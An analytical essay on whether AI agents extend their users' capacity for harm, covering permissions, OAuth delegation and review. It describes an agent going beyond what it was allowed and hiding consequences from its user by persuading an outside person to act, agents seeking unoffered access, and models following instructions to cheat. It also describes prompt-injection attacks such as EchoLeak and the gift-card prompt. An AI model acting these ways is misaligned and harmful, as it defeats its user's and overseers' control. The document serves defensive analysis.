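# Whether AI agents extend a user's capacity to cause harm

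## What the equivalence claim says and how to test it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other programs. People use agents to write and run code, manage files, claim expenses and shop. An agent's user is the person or organisation whose task it is carrying out. Agents often work through their users' accounts, so some engineers treat the agent as the user for security purposes. Oren Eini, who runs the database company RavenDB, wrote in *AI Agents Security*, a blog post of September 2025, that once an agent has only its user's access, there is "no damage the agent can cause that the user cannot also cause". A commenter whom Eini addresses as Henry agreed but added that an agent can also do damage that the user "would not cause on their own".

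The general form of the equivalence claim is that an agent can do no more harm than its user could do without it. Eini and Henry can both be right about it, because "cannot" and "would not" set different standards. "Cannot" can mean that a user lacks permission, as when a shop forbids a customer to read a neighbour's invoices, or that the user lacks the ability, as when the task is to read fifty thousand invoices in an afternoon. Claims about permission, ability and choice are therefore separate, and evidence for one may not support another.

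### How an agent acts

A language model alone turns text into text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to tools, such as a database query or a function that sends an email. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the surrounding software shows the model a list of tool definitions, and the model produces a structured request to use one of them. The software runs the request and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next step. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 policy post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input.

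In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, categorise the expense, file it) and works through them until the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it might ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the user agrees, it would read the policy and carry on. The user's request did not mention the shared drive, and the agent needed it only after the system flagged the bill. Typically, the user supplies the goal, and the agent chooses most of the individual actions in response to earlier results.

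An agent's reach is the set of actions it can carry out, whether or not anyone permitted them. Reach depends on much more than the model. Without tools, Anthropic notes, Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it, and the same agent has access to different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone. Authority is the set of actions that a person or program has permission to take. In practice, reach and authority are connected by credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a computer accepts as proof of authority. This proof is often weak. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service that receives a fixed key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked program that holds the same key. Reach therefore depends on what the credentials and the flaws in the software allow, which may differ from what the rules permit.

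### Three baselines

Write R for the agent's reach. To say that R is no larger than what the user has, one needs a second set to compare it with, and there are at least three candidates:

- A, the actions the user has permission to take;
- F, the actions the user could carry out without the agent, given the skill, time and money they have;
- W, the actions the user would choose to take if they were possible and the user understood them.

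The permission version of the claim is that the agent can do only what its user is permitted to do, written R ⊆ A, where ⊆ means "lies within". An engineer can test this by logging the agent in as one user and trying to obtain something that user is not permitted to have. One success refutes the claim. Failed attempts prove little by themselves, but a developer can also enforce the limit in software that the model cannot alter, and the case for the claim then rests on ordinary code.

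Under the ability version, R ⊆ F, the agent can do only what its user could have done anyway. Researchers can test this by comparing what people achieve with the agent to what similar people achieve without it. They call the difference uplift. Eini grants that an agent is faster than its user and treats this as a minor exception, but how minor it is depends largely on what counts as one action. Any customer can open a single invoice, so speed matters little if each invoice is counted separately. If the action is opening fifty thousand invoices by evening, the agent can do something the customer cannot. Counting the whole batch as one action seems better for judging harm, because time and cost are a large part of what stops people from doing damage.

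The choice version needs a different form, one about what the agent does rather than what it can do. Let H be the harmful actions the agent actually takes. The choice version is then H ⊆ W, meaning that the user would have chosen any harm the agent does. R ⊆ W would be false, because any agent that can place an order can place a ruinous one that its user would not have chosen.

Testing this requires a record of what agents did and some way of knowing what their users would have accepted. The second is hard to get, and users' approvals are a poor substitute. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the requests that coding agents make before acting. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are self-reports from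 a convenience sample, and the first figure is probably too high. One interviewee described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they expected. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, which amounts to keeping A and W separate.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the "errant tool problem", in which an agent exceeds its user's wishes, and the "bad tool problem", in which an agent lets a malicious user act faster and at greater scale. An errant tool is a counterexample to the choice version, and a bad tool is a counterexample to the ability version. A bad tool may still fully satisfy the choice version, because the malicious user gets what they wanted.

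### A shop's assistant

Eini's example of an online shop works for all three versions if the assistant can place orders as well as fill a cart. Built roughly as Eini would build it, the assistant reads the logged-in customer's invoices and searches the public catalogue, which shows whether an item is in stock but not how many the shop holds. Eini explains that in RavenDB's implementation, the application sets the customer's identity when the conversation begins, and the model cannot change it. Every action passes through the shop's usual checks, so if a customer under eighteen asks for alcohol, the cart software rejects the request regardless of the model's output.

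The permission version holds for this assistant, provided the code is sound. The ability version holds for single orders but is doubtful for bulk requests, because Eini suggests letting the agent pull every invoice in a date range, which a shop's web pages do not usually make easy. The choice version remains open, because the assistant may order anything the customer may order, and the design has no check that would catch an order for forty cheeses when the customer wanted four.

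Small changes to the shop make the versions come apart completely.

Suppose the shop sets no limit on the number of orders. A restaurant's buyer, who cannot program, tells the assistant to keep the kitchen stocked, and overnight it places two thousand small orders, each with its own delivery fee. The buyer was allowed to place every order, so the permission version of the claim holds. The other two versions fail because the buyer could not have placed two thousand orders by hand in a night and would not have wanted to.

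Suppose instead that the shop's website has a flaw that lets anyone see another customer's invoices by changing the customer number in the page's address. The assistant uses the same pages as a customer would, at an ordinary human pace, and opens a neighbour's invoice unasked while looking for an old price. The ability version holds because any customer could have done this, even though no customer is allowed to and this one did not want it done.

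In the final case, a customer wants a competitor's order history but has no idea how to get it. The customer asks the assistant, which finds and exploits a weakness that only a skilled intruder would have found. The customer chose exactly this harm but had neither the permission nor the ability to cause it, so only the choice version of the equivalence claim holds.

The last case shows that the choice version does not guarantee safety in general. That version matters most to the user, who does not want unwelcome surprises, while the shop has more reason to care about the permission version. Third parties, who agreed to nothing, also have a stake in the ability version, because a user's lack of skill or time may be their only protection.

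### Same actions, different expected harm

Suppose that the assistant and the customer have exactly the same possible actions. They can still differ in how much harm to expect from them, because a list of possible actions contains no information about how often anyone takes them. For an actor x, over some fixed period,

expected harm = Σ pₓ(a) × s(a)

where the sum runs over every action a within the actor's reach, pₓ(a) is the probability that x takes that action during the period, and s(a) is the severity of the harm if x does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this product of probability and severity is the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and it entered risk analysis through a study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. Some philosophers think it leaves out too much. The argument here needs only the weaker premise that probability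 matters.

Suppose a wrong quantity costs $50 to correct, the customer mistypes one order in 1,000, and the assistant misreads one in 100. The expected harm per order is then 5 cents for the customer and 50 cents for the assistant. If the assistant also places ten orders in the time the customer takes to place one, its expected harm over that time is $5, a hundred times the customer's, even though both can take the same actions. If the assistant made fewer errors than the customer, it might be the safer of the two.

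The ability version does put a ceiling on expected harm. If R ⊆ F, the most severe single action open to the agent is no worse than the most severe one open to the user. If the user's most severe action has severity m, then either of them has an expected harm of at most n × m over n actions. People rarely do the worst thing they could, so a user's expected harm is normally far below this ceiling, but the ability version does not guarantee that the agent's is too. There are reasons to think the agent and the user differ in how likely they are to take harmful actions. One of Eini's commenters points out that an agent reading product reviews may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in them. Riedl and Desai observe that the law restrains human agents through financial and even criminal penalties, which do not apply to software.

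The formula also treats harms as separate even when they are not. Reading a private file and sending a message may each be harmless, but Surapani and colleagues note that an agent with permission to do both can leak the file. The simplest fix is to count such a combination as one action with its own probability and severity.

### Delegated permission, persistent access and inferred intent

Delegated permission is authority that a user passes to an agent, usually through a login or access token. It is a difficult case for the permission version because the token seldom specifies the task. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user writes "triage these tickets", which states a goal but gives no list of permitted operations that a computer could check. Common token scopes such as files.read don't specify the purpose, the relevant documents or when the task ends, so an agent holding that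 scope can open files unrelated to the task. Whether this contradicts the permission version depends on whether A means everything the user may do or only what the user handed over for this task. The broad reading is much easier to satisfy but protects the user less.

Persistent access is access that an agent keeps between tasks or while its user is absent. A reference page on Microsoft's sign-in system, *offline_access*, describes a setting that lets an application see and update a user's data when the user is not using it. The page correctly adds that the setting grants no additional permissions, which is why persistent access challenges the ability version first. F includes the user's time, and no customer can watch a shop's prices every hour of every night.

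The permission version becomes harder to defend if the user's authority later ends but the credential still works. Keycloak's *Offline access*, documentation for a widely used login server, describes a token that never expires and stays valid after the user logs out. A buyer who changes jobs could leave such a token behind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes settings an agent should have access only for as long as the immediate task takes. The other remedy is revocation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that most commercial agents let users change permissions they have already granted, but few of the research systems do.

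Inferred intent, which is what the agent thinks its user wants where the instructions do not say, weakens the choice version of the claim. Human agents have the same difficulty. Riedl and Desai give the case of someone told to send a document overnight for up to $100. The law treats the choice of carrier as implied authority, so paying $95 for the more reliable service is probably fine, while paying $150 is not. For software, they cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Any shopper could have made that purchase, but few would have. Anthropic trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is encouraging but does not show that Claude pauses at the right moments.

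Eini's demonstration of a shop assistant contains a mild case. A customer asks whether there is enough stock to repeat the last two orders. Three products, of which the customer had ordered 76 units, fall short. The customer asks for alternatives, the assistant's written reply names six products, and the customer types "Add it all to my cart". The assistant adds 168 units of eight products, including at least two that the written reply had not named and one that it had described as discontinued. Perhaps the customer wanted all of that, but "it all" could also have meant one substitute for each of the three products. The customer could correct the cart in a minute, but an assistant that could place orders would have bought more than twice the quantity the customer set out to replace.

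## The case that an agent can do no more harm than its user

Eini's case for the equivalence claim rests on what an agent is permitted to do, and it assumes that the model will sometimes misbehave. Eini published it in *AI Agents Security* in September 2025, the same month RavenDB launched a product that builds agents on this design (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Eini therefore had a commercial interest in the argument, but most of it concerns ordinary access control, which others can check without trusting RavenDB.

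### Eini's argument

Eini observes that anyone can talk a model out of its instructions with a "strongly worded letter to the editor". A developer can buy a smarter model or have a second model check the first, but both cost more, and the check also slows the agent down. Eini would rather make the harmful action impossible than try to stop the model from attempting it.

To do this, a company should treat the agent as an outside party, even if the company built it. Eini compares the agent to a defence attorney visiting a client in prison. The prison lets the attorney in but does not expect the attorney to be on its side. The company then gives the agent only the access that the customer it represents has. Finally, the agent may not change anything directly. Its orders go through the same validation and are recorded in the same audit trail as the customer's.

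If the company has done all this, a customer who tricks the agent into asking for a neighbour's orders gains nothing. Eini says the trick should have the same effect as editing the customer number in a page's address, which does nothing on a well-built site. Any resulting problems, Eini says, fall on the user who tried the trick.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A cleverer hostile prompt changes which requests the agent sends, but not which ones the shop grants. Eini calls this the right design for "most" agentic systems, which leaves room for exceptions.

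RavenDB itself enforces the limit on reading. According to RavenDB's *AI agents*, a page of security documentation, the model has no direct access to the database and can only request queries, which are read-only. For actions, however, RavenDB passes the model's request to code the developer has written, and Eini explains in a tutorial on the same blog that the developer alone is responsible for what happens next. The tutorial's code for filling a cart prints the product and quantity and replies "Added to cart" without checking anything. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a real shop's developer would have to add the validation on which Eini's argument relies.

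### How on-behalf-of access works

The general form of Eini's design is on-behalf-of access, in which a service checks each of the agent's requests against the permissions of the user it serves. It usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of a person's account without learning the password. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out how an agent obtains its token, and Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains the check that follows. Together they give this sequence:

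1. The user signs in to an application, such as a chat window, and the application receives a token that identifies the user.
2. The application passes this token to the agent's software.
3. The agent's software proves its own identity to the login server with a separate credential and receives a second token.
4. The agent sends both tokens to the login server and asks for access to a particular service with a particular scope, such as reading files.
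5. The login server confirms that the user's token was intended for this agent and that the second token belongs to it. It then issues a new token for the service.
6. The agent attaches the new token to its requests. For each one, the service checks that the token covers this kind of action and that the user has rights to this particular item. If either check fails, the service refuses.

The new token can be very limited. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues that defines such exchanges, gives an example of a token that works for one backend service and expires after a minute.

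Let A again be the set of actions the user is permitted to take, and let S be the set that the token's scope covers. An agent using the token may take only actions in both sets, A ∩ S. Because A ∩ S is always a subset of A, even an overly broad scope cannot give the agent more authority than its user has. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap the "effective permission" and gives the example of an application with permission to update every profile in an organisation. Someone running it can edit a colleague's profile only if they have that right themselves. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* states the result without qualification: "Your app can never have more privileges than the signed-in user."

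Microsoft's own example is similar to Eini's example of the neighbour. Alice uses an application to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, and the application has the scope for reading files. It can open the file if it is in Alice's drive, but not if it is in someone else's, because Alice has no right to read that file.

Suppose a customer of the shop types that they are now an administrator and asks to see a neighbour's orders. Even if the model accepts the claim and sends the request, the token still identifies the customer, so the shop's server finds that the orders belong to someone else and refuses.

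The token can present the agent to a service in two ways. Under what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both. Eini's remark that agents "are the user" from a security standpoint fits impersonation better. Both methods can limit access equally well, but they leave different records. According to tianpan.co's *The OAuth Scope Your Agent Inherited When On-Behalf-Of Quietly Became Act-As* (2026), when a hostile instruction takes over an agent that holds a user's token, the service logs the action as the user's, and the security team sees the user as the actor. The shared audit trail, which Eini counts as a safeguard, may then lead investigators to the wrong party.

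Naming both parties in the token would help, but the standards are unfinished. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications provide the components but no consistent way to represent who acted for whom. An earlier draft specifically for AI agents, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), expired in February 2026.

### Conditions for the guarantee

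The reasoning about A ∩ S covers only what an agent does with its on-behalf-of token. Its full reach is

R = (A ∩ S) ∪ P ∪ C

where ∪ combines the sets, P is what the agent can do under authority of its own, and C is what it can do with any other credentials it can get hold of. The permission version, R ⊆ A, therefore requires that neither P nor C contain anything outside A.

An agent may have authority of its own. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* offers developers a choice between on-behalf-of access and giving the agent its own identity, with separate permissions, for work such as scheduled tasks and monitoring. No user's permissions limit an agent that has its own identity. In the on-behalf-of flow, Microsoft attaches roles only to the user, so that a user cannot gain permissions by going through the application.

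Delegated access, in which an agent acts on behalf of a user with that user's permissions, suits unattended work less well than work done while the user is present. Microsoft's agents can use refresh tokens to continue in the background, but the company's general guidance is that delegated access is usually a poor choice for automation without a signed-in user. The alternative is often a service account, which belongs to a program and may have wider permissions than any one user.

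Stray credentials are a separate problem, because limiting an agent's token achieves little if the agent can also open a configuration file that contains the database password. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that in August 2025 attackers used compromised tokens from Drift, a third-party application connected to Salesforce, to enter the systems of hundreds of organisations, each of which validated the tokens independently. The report concerns human attackers, but an agent that could read such a store of tokens could get in the same way.

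The server's checks also have to be sound, and programmers often leave them out. This flaw, called *broken object level authorization*, is first on the 2023 list of API security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. (An API is an interface through which programs send requests.) It exposed the neighbour's invoice in the earlier shop example. The recommended fix is to check every request and to take the user's identity from the login session, never from what the client sends. Without these checks, Eini's comparison between fooling the agent and editing the address still holds, but either method would expose the invoice.

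Even a perfect check enforces only the permissions someone has set. If an employer has accidentally opened the payroll folder to all staff, an agent can read it for any employee who asks, and the server will correctly report that the employee has access. Amazon blamed misconfigured access, not AI, for an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. Such mistakes refute the permission version if A means the permissions the employer intended to give, but not if it means the permissions on record. The employer probably cares about the intended permissions.

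### The right to delegate

A normative argument accompanies the technical one, holding that a person who may do something by hand may also have a machine do it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defends a qualified form of this argument for online accounts. Under the revocable right it proposes, an agent acts as the account holder's representative and may do only what the holder may already do. The right covers only how the holder acts, so a customer who may place an order gains no new entitlement by using software to place it. The platform keeps control of its servers and code, but it can no longer require the customer to place the order by hand.

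The argument for limiting a platform's veto over agents is economic. Users spend time setting up workflows, and agent providers spend money adapting their products to a platform. If the platform can ban agents at will, it can wait until both have invested and then demand a share of the proceeds. Users and providers who expect this invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem.

Zhang and Xu model bargaining among the user, the provider and the platform. Let v be the value that the user and provider can produce without the platform's cooperation. It is zero if the platform controls delegation, but if the user does, it is positive and grows with what the user and provider invest. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. For given investments, protecting the user's control of delegation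 raises the payoffs of the user and the provider by v/6 each and lowers the platform's by v/3. The user and provider therefore gain more from investing.

The model also includes the main objection to an unconditional right. Automated use can leak private data, overload systems or make fraud easier, and much of the harm falls on the platform and third parties. The provider can reduce these risks, but under the payoff formula it pays the whole cost and gets only a third of the benefit. Zhang and Xu therefore recommend certification. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could exclude agents that fail requirements on things like logging, revocation and request rates. Certification beat both simpler rules in 13 of the 14 variants they simulated. They chose the parameter values for illustration, so the result supports their reasoning more than any estimate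 of the gains.

The principle is more convincing for some accounts than for others. Zhang and Xu compare Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over a shopping agent to a dispute over an assistant inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. A shopping agent mostly saves its user time, but an agent in a messaging account reads messages from other people who haven't delegated anything to it.

Zhang and Xu also want additional confirmation before an agent makes an irreversible payment, deletes important data or changes security settings. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with strict equivalence, because it treats acting through an agent as a source of risk. Users can still have the right to delegate, just as an owner may lend a car to a worse driver, but their permission does not make the agent safer.

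### Risk to the user and risk to the system

In the comments below Eini's post, Henry, who distinguished "cannot" from "would not", tests the argument against a different attacker. He imagines someone sharing a helpful-looking prompt with hidden instructions to buy gift cards and send them to the attacker. Customers paste the prompt into the shop's assistant. They have permission to buy gift cards, so every check passes. Henry adds that no attacker is needed, since a model might wrongly infer that its user wants to increase a monthly contribution tenfold.

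Eini accepts that these are security issues but puts them on "a whole different level". If Eini gave Henry a line of scrambled code and Henry ran it, Henry would be in the same situation with no AI involved. Eini distinguishes risks to the user from risks to the system. A grandmother who buys gift cards because a caller claims to be a grandson in need of bail has a problem, but the bank does not. Eini says it would be different if the caller could trick the bank's teller in the same way.

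The distinction is useful to anyone designing a shop, because a loss within one customer's account is much easier to contain than a leak of every customer's orders. On-behalf-of access makes such a leak much less likely.

The reply gives up part of the original argument, in which the person who manipulated the agent was also the person harmed. In the gift-card case, they are different people. The attacker had no access to the customer's account but can now use the agent to do whatever the token allows. The agent has still done nothing its user was forbidden to do, so the permission version holds. The choice version fails because the customer bears a loss that the attacker caused.

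The concession is larger when the user is an employee. Henry also worried about users who are "inside the system", such as a bank representative, an HR department or a developer who has just received temporary access to live systems. Eini's own analogy supports the worry, because the teller is the person who must not be fooled. An agent with exactly a teller's permissions can reach customers' accounts, so hijacking it puts the system at risk even if every condition of the design holds. Okta, which sells identity software, describes a similar exploit of a workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The exploit, called EchoLeak, was disclosed by the firm Aim Security in June 2025. It used hidden prompts in emails, required no click from the recipient, and received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

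An employer can respond by narrowing S. For example, a bank could let a teller's agent look up only one account at a time and move no money. This protects the bank because the agent has less access than the teller, but it is a different policy from treating the agent as the user.

Microsoft has adopted a version of this policy. It says in its documentation on authorising agents that delegated permission "ensures the agent can't exceed that user's access", yet it also bars agents from many powerful roles and permissions because, it says, these assume "a human administrator with careful intent". For example, an administrator may grant an ordinary application, but not an agent, permission to edit every user's profile. If an agent were equivalent to the administrator it served, there would be little reason for the ban. Microsoft still allows agents to hold roles such as Exchange Administrator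 and SharePoint Administrator, which cover an organisation's email and shared files.

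## The case that an agent adds to its user's reach

Microsoft's ban makes sense if a permission is more dangerous when an agent holds it than when an administrator does. Two arguments support that view. The amplification argument is that an agent with exactly its user's permissions still lets the user do more, because it adds skill, speed, parallel work and tireless attention. The independent-reach argument is that an agent has a reach of its own, because it chooses the steps, can acquire access along the way and keeps acting when nobody is watching.

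Amplification is mostly Riedl and Desai's bad tool problem, and independent reach is mostly their errant tool problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned of both in its 2024 report *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*: easier misuse by scammers and cybercriminals, and more serious accidents. A safeguard against misuse may do nothing to prevent accidents, and vice versa.

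### Amplification

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, contains an early statement of the amplification argument in a list of benefits. Shavit and colleagues expected agents to complete tasks beyond their users' skills, such as specialised coding, and to let one user take many more actions than before. Their example is a radiology agent that compiles reports and asks patients follow-up questions, so that one radiologist can see many more patients. The amplification argument adds only that a careless or malicious user gets the same advantages. The agent does not change the user's permissions (A), but it lets the user do things outside F, the set of what they could do alone.

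People often set permissions with human limits in mind. Suppose a bank lets each teller look up any customer's account. A teller looks up perhaps fifty a day, so the bank never sets a maximum. An agent with the same permission could copy every account overnight, and each lookup would pass the bank's checks.

Agents can also do more by working in parallel. *TClone* (2026) describes software that copies an agent's working environment so that the agent can try several approaches at once, and it warns that each copy may send messages, submit forms or call outside services. It also reports that, on a set of office and coding tasks, an ordinary machine exposed more than 100,000 files, while both people and agents used only a tiny fraction of them. Such unused access is fairly safe with a person who has neither the time nor a reason to explore it.

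Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that American legal rules on automated access developed in response to scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Scrapers mostly did things that no human user could do alone, often for a company's profit. An agent can also work at that scale, but a developer can limit it to what its user could do and is entitled to do. Pattison and colleagues conclude that agents have "different social costs and benefits" and that society should reconsider which automated services may use which sites.

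They want agents to have more access, and they compare an agent to a browser that the user has chosen. But they require the agent to stay "subject to limits that the user would also be constrained by", and a person's slowness is arguably one of those limits. Platforms have told them that an agent answering a single query may generate twenty times the web traffic of a human user. They would let a site restrict agents in proportion to concrete harms such as server load. This seems right, but it means the browser comparison establishes what the user is entitled to do without establishing how much of it an agent may do.

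### Independent reach

The independent-reach argument owes much to Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which appeared when products such as AutoGPT were new. Chan and colleagues were answering the view that designers fully control what their software does. They identified four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

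- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact, the degree to which it affects the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes up the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the user no longer decides which papers matter. Chan and colleagues treat agency as distinct from bugs, so a system can cause harm without having a fault that an engineer could identify. They also insist that calling software agentic takes no responsibility away from people. One can therefore accept that an agent adds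 to its user's reach and still hold the user or the provider accountable.

Agents can cause harm more directly than chatbots. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by deploying malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. When an agent takes over that person's role, it also removes someone who might have refused to carry out the harmful act.

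An agent that chooses its own steps may also find a way around a restriction. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send email but not to take some other action. It emails someone outside the system and persuades them to take that action, while hiding the likely consequences from the user. Every request passes the on-behalf-of access checks, because the agent is allowed to send email and the recipient is allowed to act. Counting the agent's credentials would not reveal this route. The example may be consistent with the ability version of the equivalence claim, since the user could have sent the same email, but it contradicts the choice version.

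To explain why an agent would seek access that nobody offered it, Chan and colleagues point to instrumental goals, such as money or control over other people or systems, which are useful for reaching many other goals. Their evidence was thin, a study in which language models with more reinforcement learning expressed such goals more often. They warned that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it. Evidence about what agents do, such as the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is much more useful here.

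Long unattended runs create a further difficulty because individually harmless actions can combine to cause harm. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that the number of dangerous sequences grows with their length. Checking every sequence soon becomes impractical, since an agent with ten possible actions at each step has a thousand possible sequences of three steps and 10²⁰ of twenty. Osogami proposes that regulators allow T consecutive actions without human involvement only after strong evidence that all runs of T − 1 actions are safe. Length is a crude measure, as Osogami partly concedes, because one deletion can do more damage than a thousand searches. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, but the reasoning applies equally to smaller harms, such as the loss of a company's files.

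### When is the agent safer than the person?

Suppose an office worker takes 200 actions a day on a company's records, and one action in 10,000 destroys something. An agent with the same permissions and error rate takes 20,000 actions a day. On average, the worker would make one destructive error every fifty days, and the agent would make two every day.

Review can reduce this. Let N be the number of actions, e the chance that any one of them is destructive, r the share that someone reviews beforehand, and c the share of destructive actions that the reviewer catches. Then, if the reviewed actions are a random sample,

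expected destructive errors = N × e × (1 − r × c).

A test by Anthropic suggests realistic values of c. According to the developer blog Hyrax, human testers caught a dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier caught 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An agent's ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than these test commands.

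| Who acts | Actions a day | Chance that an action is destructive | Share reviewed | Share of destructive actions caught in review | Expected errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | none | – | 0.02 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none | – | 2 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | all | 13.6% | 1.73 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | half | 89% | 1.11 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | all | 89% | 0.22 |
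| Agent | 20,000 | 1 in 110,000 | all | 89% | 0.02 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | none | – | 0.02 |

The agent must be a hundred times as accurate as the worker to do no more damage in a day without review, or eleven times as accurate if the classifier checks everything.

A person cannot properly review every action at this volume, because an eight-hour day leaves 1.4 seconds for each. It would be more sensible to review only actions that can destroy something. If those make up 5% of the total, the reviewer has about 29 seconds for each. People might not use that time well. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

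Comparing daily totals may overstate the risk an agent adds, however. If the company needs 20,000 actions done each day anyway, it would otherwise employ a hundred workers, who would together also make two errors a day. The agent is then safer if its error rate after review is lower than theirs. The daily comparison is right when the agent creates activity that would not otherwise have happened. Many real cases will mix the two, because an agent may replace human work but need more actions than a person to finish the same task. If it needed twenty times as many, its error rate per action would have to be one-twentieth of a person's to produce the same number of errors.

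An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen all at once. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have made for agents, notes that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one model's failure can spread to every agent built on it. A hundred workers make mostly unrelated mistakes, but a hundred copies of an agent might make none for 99 days and 200 on the hundredth. That is much harder to recover from than two mistakes every day, though the average is the same.

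A company can directly limit the damage an agent does in a day. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, recommends giving each caller a budget of disruptive actions that refills over time. If the agent can make no more changes a day than the worker does, and is equally accurate with each, it should cause no more destructive errors. The budget doesn't limit how fast the agent can read, so it does little to prevent leaks.

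All of these figures concern accidents. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant approvals but worries more about prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak. An attacker looks for the cases a reviewer misses, and an average catch rate is a poor guide to those.

### Scripts and hired staff

Defenders of the equivalence claim can reply that people have always multiplied their effort. One developer interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) called an agent "just a tool for the office worker" and said the worker is to blame if it works badly. Another disagreed, saying a company would not want to fire an employee over an agent's mistake.

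Even an ordinary script extends what its user can do. In the automation chapter of its guide to running large computer systems, Google calls automation "a force multiplier, not a panacea" and says that once someone has automated a task, anyone can carry it out. A script therefore supplies skill as well as speed. Scripts can also do serious damage. Google's engineers had set up one storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, an automated process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and it wiped the entire cluster. Google had other copies of the data, so the loss was not permanent.

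This is a good answer to anyone who thinks amplification began with AI. It does not defend the ability version of the equivalence claim, because a script also lets people do what they could not do by hand. Defending that version would require including in F every script and employee the user could realistically obtain. An agent would then add little to the abilities of a large software company but a great deal to those of a restaurant's buyer who cannot program.

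A programmer writes a script's steps in advance, while an agent's model selects them as it works. Colleagues can therefore read and test a script's steps before it runs, and Google advises keeping automated procedures to well-defined domains. After the cluster was lost, engineers could look for the faulty rule and correct it for every machine at once. With an agent, colleagues can check only the instruction in advance, and they would find nothing wrong with "keep the kitchen stocked".

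Hired staff are the closer comparison because they also choose their own steps, but they differ from AI agents in what they will refuse to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with games in which lying paid. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. Language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

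The same research suggests that delegation can change what users choose. In one experiment, 597 people saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who had to write explicit rules for a machine, and to about 15% among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating. This is a strict standard, but the main result held when they analysed the reported rolls instead. The finding complicates the choice version, which treats W, the actions a user would choose, as fixed, because people who would not lie themselves may still set a goal that leads a machine to report something false.

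Staff can also be worse than agents because they may steal for personal gain. Pattison and colleagues point out that an agent gets no private benefit from the content it fetches for its user. But *AI agent agency* argues that an agent's loyalty is divided, because the companies that train, host and provide it also set rules for its behaviour.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can check, such as whether permissions hold in working systems, including when an agent finds a stray credential or persuades someone else to act. If permissions fail, the independent-reach argument succeeds even for users who mean no harm. The amplification argument is unaffected if they hold, because perfect permissions are already one of its premises.

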